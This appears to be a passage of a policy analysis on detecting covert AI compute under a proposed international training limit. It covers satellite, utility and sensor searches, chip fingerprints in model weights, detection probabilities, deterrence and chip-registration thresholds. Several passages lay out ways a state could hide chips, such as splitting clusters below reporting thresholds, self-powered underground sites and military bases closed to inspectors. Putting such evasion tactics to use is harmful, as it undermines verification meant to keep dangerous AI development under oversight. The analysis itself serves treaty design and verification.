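People also make mistakes with these images, even when they have an address. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used satellite and aerial images and maps of building outlines to check the locations of very large American data centers. It warns that images can be out of date, that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that some new facilities don't appear in the images or maps yet.

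A detection limit in megawatts will also allow more hidden compute over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 while its power rises only to 395 MW. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. With that mix of chips, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as with today's. A covert project would benefit only if it could get the newer chips.

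### Electricity data

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a data center draws a large and nearly constant amount. An inspector with a utility's records could look for this flat pattern. The utility would have to cooperate, though, and a cheating government could tell it not to.

Many other businesses have the same pattern. *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, estimates that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. This range is probably too low, because many Chinese and company-owned sites were missing from the data. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 MW continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW.

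At 1 MW, the number of data centers worldwide is between 1,325 and 30,000, and large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges look similar in electricity records. At 100 kW, a data center is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers. Electricity data can therefore strengthen or weaken suspicion about a particular building, but can rarely identify it as an AI site.

National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal the chips either. The hypothetical state's entire stock would draw about 300 MW. China uses more than 1,000 GW on average, so a stock of that size there would account for less than 0.03% of demand.

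Utility records also miss any site that generates its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centers to do this could make such sites common. Generators leave other traces, such as fuel deliveries and exhaust heat, but an inspector would need a source other than utility records to see them.

### Aerial surveys and ground sensors

Drones and crewed aircraft can photograph details a few centimeters across and can view a building from the side, which helps analysts tell types of cooling units apart. The photographs still show only the outside, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial surveys to fail at about the same data center sizes as satellites. Access is harder than for satellites because a state can close its airspace, and states are the most likely owners of a large hidden site. Flights are therefore most useful where a treaty already guarantees them.

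Ground sensors can detect noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors. Inspectors have to place them near a suspected building, so they can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. The sensors are most valuable for underground sites, which cameras can't see, though Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner might be able to suppress the vibrations there.

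### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Network traffic gives intelligence agencies little help in finding a training run. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays inside the building. The traffic that crosses the outside network, such as datasets and software updates, is modest and irregular. Koopmanschap and Barten call it a weak signal at best, and one that a careful operator could eliminate.

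People are a better source, because a data center needs builders, electricians, suppliers, technicians and researchers, and any of them could report it if they could do so safely. Five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers, and two would track where AI researchers work. Employment records could reveal that a group of specialists had stopped publishing and moved to the same town, although a legal military project might produce the same pattern.

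Human sources can also be wrong. A technician may mistake a secret but permitted facility for a forbidden one, and a rival or paid informant may invent a site. Reports can arrive late, too. The Chinese security ministry's chip effort had been running for at least two years before newspapers reported it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect less information to leak from smaller facilities, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. That is surely true of each facility but less clear for a whole project. Three hundred small sites would probably need more staff in total than three large ones, and somebody has to buy the equipment for all of them. A report from a purchasing office could expose dozens of sites that satellites would miss.

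### On-site inspection

A site visit can confirm or rule out suspicions raised by the other methods. Inspectors who get inside can open the racks, identify the chips and compare them with the declaration. The risk of a false alarm is small because very little else looks like a rack of AI accelerators up close.

Inspection is also the only physical method that works on chips in storage. A warehouse full of unplugged H100s draws no power and needs no special cooling, so satellites, electricity data and vibration sensors don't reveal it. Inspectors would still need a document or an informant to find it.

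The main difficulty is access, since inspectors need the host country's permission to enter. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten class these as a way to police monitored facilities rather than find hidden ones. A search for hidden sites requires access to undeclared buildings as well, including military ones, which is a much bigger concession for a government.

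Inspectors can also visit only a limited number of sites. Suppose a treaty body had ten teams that each visited two sites a week, or about 1,000 a year in total. They could visit every data center above 10 MW within 16 months, based on Pilz and Heim's estimate of how many exist. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW would take 10 to 30 years, not counting any buildings that hadn't been identified as data centers.

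### Underwater data centers

The search methods described so far are meant for sites on land. Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could instead run a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules, cooled by the surrounding water and linked to the shore by a cable that carries power and data.

Existing underwater data centers are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW and contained no GPUs. The Chinese company Highlander is the only firm that operates underwater data centers commercially, and each of its capsules off Hainan holds about 400 servers.

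A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW. That would take 75 to 100 underwater capsules at 2 MW each, which is more power per capsule than anyone has verifiably achieved. Undersea cables can supply the power, since they already carry gigawatts, and cooling is easier than on land. The network is harder to build because it needs hundreds of switches, and the links between racks reach only about 3 meters with copper and 50 meters with the usual optical cables.

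Maintenance is the worst problem for a data center on the seabed. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, counting all causes and not just faulty chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fiber, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule underwater.

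Natick's servers failed at only about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land, which Microsoft attributed to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into equipment. But Teague and colleagues note that nitrogen doesn't protect optical links in the same way, and these links cause some of the worst problems in large clusters. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but the project would then cost far more and take much longer.

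Once a cluster was running, remote sensors would have trouble finding it:

- **Heat.** In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the surface warmed by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In very still water the surface could warm by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, which a satellite might detect. Satellites once followed warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 km, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its heat at the surface.
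- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to hear the cluster, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would then have to survey the seabed with sonar.
- **Light and radar.** Neither ordinary cameras nor radar satellites can see a capsule 30 meters down.

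Satellites are much better at spotting the construction. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large cluster needs. Few shipyards can build the capsules. Analysts can watch those yards and follow the ships, including any that switch off their tracking signals. They would miss a cluster that was in place before monitoring began, unless repair ships kept returning to it.

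Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a data center underwater is possible but less likely than hiding one on land, where it would be easier to build and maintain. Technicians can walk into an underground site or a disguised industrial building, and neither needs a fleet of specialized ships. This reasoning looks sound, but it should not reassure a treaty designer much, because the methods above have trouble finding those sites on land.

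They also suggest that a treaty could provide for permanent underwater microphones or regular surveys by underwater robots. A state's refusal would be grounds for suspicion, and so useful information, even if no one ever detected the sound of an electrical transformer.

### Chip traces in published models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report by Will DePue that draws a new kind of evidence from finished models instead of buildings. It finds traces of restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips in the published weights of six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. American officials and journalists had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using such chips, but had not published technical evidence.

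Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that the traces arise before training starts, when software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A starting value called a seed determines the numbers. The chip divides writing them among many parallel threads, and the thread count determines where each number ends up in the model. A large job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132 of these units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

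Training then overwrites most of the pattern, but some weights barely change, such as those reserved for words that never occur in the training data. The others keep a faint statistical link to their starting values. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, picked the one that best matched what was left, and tested it on weights they had kept out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, they also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

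The statistical evidence is very strong. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. With so many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, but the strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. If those cases were independent, this result would imply an accuracy of at least 88%, with 95% confidence.

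A bigger test would be hard to arrange because developers disclose so little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. It found that Zhipu AI was the only notable developer that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although journalists have widely reported that others use them.

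The main objection is that the traces show which chips created a model's starting weights, and the company could have trained the model on different ones. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* ignores this distinction. Unemployment Labs says that the traces support the inference about training without proving it, but its list of findings also describes the six models as "Blackwell-trained". The inference is reasonable, since a company with a Blackwell cluster would normally use it for training, which takes far more compute than creating the starting weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code shows that mixtures do occur, since most of its weights date from the Hopper period and a small part matches Blackwell.

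The only other explanation the researchers have identified is AMD's MI300X chip, which produces the same layouts when an operator configures it to use 148 or 152 of its units. They ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining 377 values where Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, but Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for those because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in a strange way. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so the conclusion about access to restricted hardware would hold even if the chips were AMD's.

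The traces don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in other countries, and Owen cites an estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The findings therefore don't prove smuggling, and they don't give inspectors any new sites to check.

They do indicate roughly how large the clusters were. Unemployment Labs estimates the computation in each training run from the size of the model and the amount of training data, then divides by what one chip could do in two to three months. Its best estimates run from 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips per model, though the full ranges extend from 200 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

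A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so even 3,000 of them equal only about 7,500 H100s. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, satellites might have missed all of these clusters if each had been alone in its own building. Weight analysis can therefore provide evidence about projects too small for a physical search to find.

This method would be less useful under a training limit than it is for export controls. The Chinese results are informative because the companies were not supposed to have any Blackwell chips. Under a treaty, the same company might have thousands of declared ones, and hidden ones would leave the same trace. The method also couldn't identify the hardware used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The company says it used specialized AI chips, and the researchers found no Nvidia trace in the model.

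The method also needs published weights, which a covert project would have little reason to provide. If the project offered its model only as an online service, inspectors could try the technique in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, which uses a model's behavior to identify the type of chip and software running it. Its developers intended it to let customers check that they are getting the hardware they pay for. It identifies the chips that run the model, which may differ from the ones that trained it.

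## Judging whether detection makes up for what is hidden

A search that finds nothing makes a hidden cluster less likely, but how much less depends on how good the search was and how likely a hidden cluster seemed beforehand. Suppose an official puts the chance that a country is hiding a large cluster at 20%, and a search would find such a cluster 80% of the time. Among 100 such countries, 20 would be hiding a cluster, and searches would miss four of them. Searches would also find nothing in the 80 countries without a cluster. Four of the 84 countries where searches found nothing would therefore be hiding one, so the official should now put the chance at about 5%.

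The table gives the chance that a cluster exists after an empty search, for other starting beliefs and other detection rates.

| Belief before the search | Finds 20% of clusters | Finds 50% | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 44% | 17% |

The bottom row may be the realistic one for the United States and China, since Scher and colleagues expect each to assume the other is hiding chips. An official who starts out 80% sure that the other side is hiding chips would still be 44% sure after the search that brought a less suspicious colleague down to 5%. Two governments could therefore read the same inspection report and honestly disagree about whether the treaty was working.

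The detection rate also depends on the size of the cluster. A search that finds 80% of sites with 100,000 chips might find only 5% of sites with 1,000. In that case, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of a hidden 1,000-chip site only from 20% to 19%.

Nobody has published a detection rate for sites that a state is deliberately concealing. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining every method. An enforcer could measure a rate by having one team hide decoy sites and another look for them. If the searchers found all 14 of 14 decoys, the enforcer could be 95% confident that the detection rate for decoys was at least 80%. Decoys would still be easier to find than sites that a ministry had years to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends testing claims about evasion under assumptions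 that both sides accept in advance, with independent replication and a jointly trusted panel for the secret parts.

### Methods that fail together

If three search methods each find half of all hidden sites, and their failures are independent, together they miss one site in eight. They miss more if the sites that escape one method tend to escape the others too. For example, an underground data center with its own power supply could evade satellites, aircraft and utility records.

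Suppose 30% of hidden sites cannot be found by any of the methods. If each method still finds half of all hidden sites, it must find 71% of the other 70%. Together, the three methods find 68% of hidden sites instead of 87.5%, and adding more methods with the same weakness could not raise the figure above 70%. For the official who initially put the chance of a hidden cluster at 20%, a search that found nothing would lower it to 7% instead of 3%.

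Such a site is physically plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A state that builds such reactors could probably run a large cluster without drawing power from the grid.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, but the layers are less independent when the chips are hidden. Three of them use the chips' own security features or devices attached to the chips, so they work only on chips that inspectors already know about. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well the accomplices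 lie. A small, loyal staff would weaken both, and would be harder for spies to recruit from.

Satellites and informants make a better combination, because burying cooling equipment can hide it from satellites but doesn't make the people who buried it less likely to report it. Where the evidence comes from also matters. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the draft treaty, concedes that checking how a country gathers its own chips may not be enough if that country is undermining the process. It looks to intelligence gathering and challenge inspections for further assurance.

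### False alarms and random inspections

A search also produces false leads. Suppose analysts screen 30,000 candidate sites, roughly the upper estimate for the world's data centers above 0.1 MW, and wrongly flag 1% of the legitimate ones. That means 300 unnecessary inspections. If there are three hidden sites and the screening catches 80% of them, it flags two or three, so any particular flagged site has less than a 1% chance of being a hidden one. The ten inspection teams imagined earlier, making 1,000 visits a year, could check every flagged site in about four months. If the analysts loosened their criteria to miss fewer hidden sites and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones, the same teams would need a year and a half.

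A follow-up test can shorten the list, but only if its errors differ from those of the first test. If it wrongly confirmed a random 5% of the false leads, 15 of them would remain. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for spotting underground data centers may not distinguish them from other underground construction. A satellite analyst could mistake a mine or a command bunker for a data center, and a vibration sensor could then give the same false result.

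Inspectors could also skip the screening and choose sites at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers an evader who hides groups of 16 chips inside ordinary American businesses, where the business's own power use masks that of the chips. About 235,000 sites could hold such a group. If the evader uses 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one group with 95% probability. Under simple random sampling, reaching that probability takes about 5,400 inspections in total, so the annual figure is consistent with a search lasting around two years. That is close to the 740 days that Rahman's assumptions give for the longest training run worth doing under a treaty.

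Splitting a hoard into more pieces makes this kind of search easier. If the invented state scattered its 300,000 chips in groups of 16 among the same 235,000 sites, inspectors would probably find a group within 40 visits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a scattered network would also be more exposed to whistleblowers, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites.

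These results assume that inspectors can enter any site on the list and always recognize the chips. If a government put every group of chips on military bases closed to inspectors, the chance of discovery would be zero, however many businesses the inspectors visited.

### How long a project can stay hidden

A treaty body would keep searching every year, so a cheat that has to wait longer is more likely to be caught. If the body has a 30% chance of exposing the project each year, the project stays hidden for t years with probability 0.7ᵗ. The next table shows the chance that the project is still hidden when the limit stops holding. It combines this formula with the durability calculated earlier for the invented state, and assumes that a dangerous model needs 10²⁹ FLOP with today's algorithms.

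| Yearly chance of discovery | 1.8 years (g = 6) | 4.7 years (g = 2) | 12.5 years (g = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 78% | 53% |
| 10% | 82% | 61% | 27% |
| 30% | 52% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 4% | 0.02% |

The same search is much more effective when algorithmic progress is slower. With a 30% yearly chance of discovery, the project is more likely than not to succeed at g = 6 and almost certain to fail at g = 1.3. A poor search with slow research (10% a year at g = 1.3) is about as effective as an excellent search with fast research (50% a year at g = 6). To leave the project only a 5% chance of staying hidden, the yearly chance of discovery would have to be 81% at g = 6, but only 21% at g = 1.3. A government that doubts it could reach the higher rate has a strong reason to restrict research too.

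"Discovery" here has to mean exposing the whole project. If inspectors found one of thirty equal sites and learned nothing about the other 29, the limit would last only about 18 days longer at g = 2. Finding one site is useful mainly because its purchase records, staff and network connections may lead inspectors to the others.

The constant 30% is also doubtful. The chance of discovery would probably rise over time, partly because more people would learn the secret. If 100 people know about the project and each has a 0.3% chance of reporting it in any year, the yearly chance of a report is 26%. If staff turnover adds 20 people a year, 200 will know after five years, and the chance rises to 45%. Analysts can also return to old satellite images and records with better software, which worries Daley because it applies to innocent secrets too.

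On the other hand, a site that has survived several years of searching is probably one of the well-hidden ones. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 50% yearly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average in the first year is 30%, but searchers quickly find the careless projects. After five years, about 95% of the survivors are careful, and the average chance of discovery has fallen to 12% a year. Under these assumptions, 32% of projects last 4.7 years and 13% last 12.5 years, compared with 19% and 1% if every project had a constant 30% yearly chance of discovery. A designer planning for a decade should work with something like 13%.

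### Finding it in time

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the cheat finishes the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, handles the same problem with two standards. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The "timely detection" goals set how quickly inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

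A significant quantity of chips could be the number needed to finish a forbidden training run within a year. That is about 79,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and 7.9 million for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. At g = 2, the second figure falls to about 250,000 within five years. A treaty body would therefore have to lower its chip figure every year, whereas the IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for decades.

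Timely detection is harder, because a state with plenty of chips can train quickly. The hypothetical state needs 96 days to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the chance of discovery is 30% a year, the chance during those 96 days is only 9%. If governments took 60 days to agree on a response, discovery would have to come in the first 36 days, and the chance of that is under 4%.

Inspectors therefore need to find the chips before the forbidden run starts. They may have years to do so if the owner stores the chips while waiting for better algorithms. Daley wants evidence from within training runs, as well as rapid challenges, because a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Records from within a run are useful for declared chips, but a covert project wouldn't supply them.

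Governments would also need to know how much time they had left. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to learn what the covert project could have achieved. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea. If authorities could develop such systems safely, they would have less need for a ban. But after a decade without any frontier research, they might have little idea what a hidden laboratory could do.

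### The test-ban talks

No formula can determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to live with, and Daley points out that neither came from seismology. Both sides also knew that inspectors could spy. The talks had other sticking points, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

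In a hypothetical year with 50 ambiguous tremors, one of them a bomb, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the bomb and seven would have a 14% chance. Good seismic evidence would improve both chances, but science couldn't settle whether the higher one was good enough. The 300 inspections in the false-alarm example are more than forty times the seven Washington asked for.

Sincere doubts about detection could also serve a political purpose. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a test ban emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheating state, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to muffle a test and the consequences for a state caught trying.

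People could have the same argument about a training limit. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that verification would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI thinks the number would probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but admits this is hard to predict. A senator who wanted to defeat the treaty could cite the same guess. For a 10²⁹ FLOP capability at g = 2, the limit would last 9.6 years if verification missed 10,000 H100-equivalents and 4.0 years if it missed 500,000.

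Daley expects the dispute to reinforce itself. Fear of spying makes a government limit access, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that discloses as little as possible beyond compliance and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Joint technical tests could begin before a treaty exists. Scientists did this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades.

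### Discovery in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies both on finding a covert project and on that project being slow. In a podcast post summarizing the case for the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. Larsen gives the team's estimate that AI research with a tenth of the compute would accelerate six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

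The forecast of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents is less than a hundredth of the 200 million in the scenario. If each tenfold cut in chips slowed research by the same factor, the covert project would be about 45 times slower than one with the whole world's chips, or 14 to 83 times slower across the team's range. This extrapolation is speculative and ignores whatever the project could copy. Larsen says most of the team's uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, which is also why g is so uncertain.

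The plan also leaves 11 years to find a hidden project, since it begins in 2029 and delays superintelligence until 2040. If projects had a constant 30% chance of being discovered each year, only 2% would stay hidden that long, compared with 16% for the mixture of careless and careful projects.

The team hopes new tools will find the careful covert projects. Larsen wants to speed up work on lie detectors and on AI auditing that protects privacy, which the supplement on covert projects calls "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. A reliable lie detector would greatly reduce the weakness that whistleblowing and interviews share, because even a loyal accomplice could no longer hide the truth. But nobody has one yet, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Larsen would support the work only if it were open enough to stop one government or company from taking control of it.

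In the comments on Larsen's post, a reader worried that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough for a secret project to build a superintelligence. Someone replied that Plan A strictly limits algorithmic progress and lets legal projects grow mainly by adding chips, because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. A follow-up question was what would stop a secret project from discovering on its own the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Plan A's limits on legal research reduce what a covert project can copy, but they don't prevent it from making its own discoveries. Its small share of compute would slow its experiments, but it could still find such an algorithm by luck.

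A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. The commenter considers the plan's verification system "uniquely good" but argues that the people in charge can still explain away evidence of cheating. This is a good reason to doubt the calculations above, which all assume that discovery leads to action.

### Making discovery deter

Deterrence depends on what a cheat expects to lose as well as on the chance of discovery. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a simple rule, in which a rational actor cheats only if

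chance of discovery × penalty < chance of escape × gain

With a 30% yearly search at g = 6, the invented state has a 48% chance of being discovered before the limit fails, so the penalty must be slightly larger than the gain. At g = 2 the chance is 81%, and a penalty of about a quarter of the gain is enough. Slower research therefore makes modest penalties more effective.

The rule is less reassuring if the gain is enormous. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case sanctions would seem minor by comparison. Threatening to punish a state after it has the model is also less credible, because the model may help it resist. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means stopping the project from succeeding. Denial is safer when the gain could be this large.

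MIRI describes a response that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to destroying AI infrastructure. It expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to accept the risk of military retaliation. That is plausible, but leaders with that belief would also have the least reason to cheat, so the threat has to deter a government that thinks it can control what it builds.

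Daley suggests milder steps, including extra inspections and the loss of market access. These are easier to carry out when the evidence is ambiguous, but sanctions can take years to hurt and the invented state needs only 96 days. The first response should therefore be immediate access to the suspected site, with any chips there switched off while inspectors investigate. If the host refuses, the treaty can treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. This protects against abuse, but it could use up the 60 days in the earlier example unless the parties agree on deadlines beforehand.

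An honest government could also respond by leaving the agreement, which may be the most dangerous option. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder", a growing stock of legal chips that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the rules collapsed. In the scenario, those chips outnumber the median hidden stock by more than a hundred to one, so withdrawing in protest at 1.5 million hidden chips could free nearly 200 million legal ones from the rules.

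## Getting existing chips declared

Searches rarely find small sites, so a training limit depends on owners reporting most of their chips. In their summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection probably fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make owners report anything above 16. Between those two sizes, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and owners' honesty, so the wording of the reporting rule matters a lot.

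### Which chips count

The draft treaty covers any hardware that an owner could use for AI, so nobody can escape the rule by selling an AI chip under another name. But the rule also covers some harmless owners. A big internet café might have to register, because about 50 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards in one building would exceed the threshold under the draft's formula.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A mainly regulates specialized AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this choice by pointing out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. Linking ordinary devices together to train AI is also very inefficient. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could commandeer in secret. If production of consumer hardware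 seemed likely to double, the plan would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't be used for training.

The narrower rule is easier to obey, but gaming cards are far better at this work than phones. A warehouse with 50,000 RTX 4090s would have the raw speed of almost 17,000 H100s. A reasonable compromise would be to list AI chips by name and count other hardware only above a higher threshold, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents in one building. That is about 3,000 RTX 4090s, more than any gaming café is likely to own.

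### The smallest cluster that must be declared

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would own that many by accident. Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because a lower threshold would be even less practical. The treaty's technical body could lower the threshold to eight chips if necessary.

A cheater could still train one model across many sites that are each below the registration threshold and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was linked to the others. In April 2026 MIRI therefore proposed also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

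A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train without splitting the model across slow internet links. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for roughly 80 billion parameters. A limit on speed alone is therefore least restrictive for slow chips with a lot of memory, as the next table shows.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips allowed unregistered, speed limit only | With the memory limit added |
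|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 13 |

Under the original rule, an unregistered site could hold 107 of Nvidia's H20s, with enough memory for a model of about 640 billion parameters.

MIRI estimates that the memory test would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. Both figures come from Rahman's simulator, so the exact factors are uncertain, but the test would clearly raise both the cost and the number of sites.

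The change would also affect some honest owners. A single server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has only about 11 H100-equivalents of speed but 1,536 GB of memory, so a university department that owned one would have to register it. That seems a reasonable burden. The memory test would have no effect on a state that hides its chips in large buildings, since those sites already break the original rule.

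### Who reports, and by when

Under the draft treaty, owners would report their chips to their own government, which would send a register to the treaty body. The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the network connections between them. Data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually keep operating where they are once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger monitored site, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

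Plan A requires registration from chip factories, the customers who buy the chips and the data centers that house them. Customers also need permission to resell. This adds paperwork but makes lying harder. If a company registers 9,000 chips and the factory's records show that it bought 10,000, an inspector can ask the company about the other 1,000. The cross-check is weaker when a government is behind the hiding, because it can tell its own companies what to write, although it can't change a foreign manufacturer's sales records.

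Scher and colleagues set deadlines by the size of the cluster. The deadlines closely match the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach their 10²⁴ FLOP ban, at the optimistic speed they assume:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should have located it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

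This order is sensible because authorities deal first with the clusters that could break the ban soonest. It also secures most of the chips quickly, since most are in a few large sites.

The schedule doesn't quite fit the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips. The two-year figure looks more realistic for the smallest ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging also gives states more opportunities to hide chips. The owner of a 5,000-chip cluster could use the first ten days to split it into 50 groups of 100, which the authorities would not expect to find until day 100. To make this harder, the draft forbids splitting clusters and requires owners to report from the first day, whatever the size of their cluster. Inspectors would also go to the big data centers immediately to stop anyone from taking chips out.

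### Plan A's declared sites

In Plan A, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each country's auditors could inspect the whitesites on the other's territory. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center.

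Astral Codex Ten gives the share of existing chips tracked as 98.5%, but the plan's own median forecast is that about 0.75% would be hidden, which would leave 99.25% tracked. The 99% that Rodriguez and Cox give is the share of compute in data centers large enough to declare, not the share of chips tracked.

All of these are shares of the world's chips, which makes them sound better than they are. If China held 10% of world compute when the deal began, about its share today, then hiding 0.75% of the world total would mean hiding 7.5% of its own chips, and hiding 1.5% would mean hiding 15%. The result therefore doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's description of it as at least 98.5% of China's own chips in whitesites. An American official who wants to know whether China has declared everything needs the percentage of China's own chips.

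### Checking that nothing is missing

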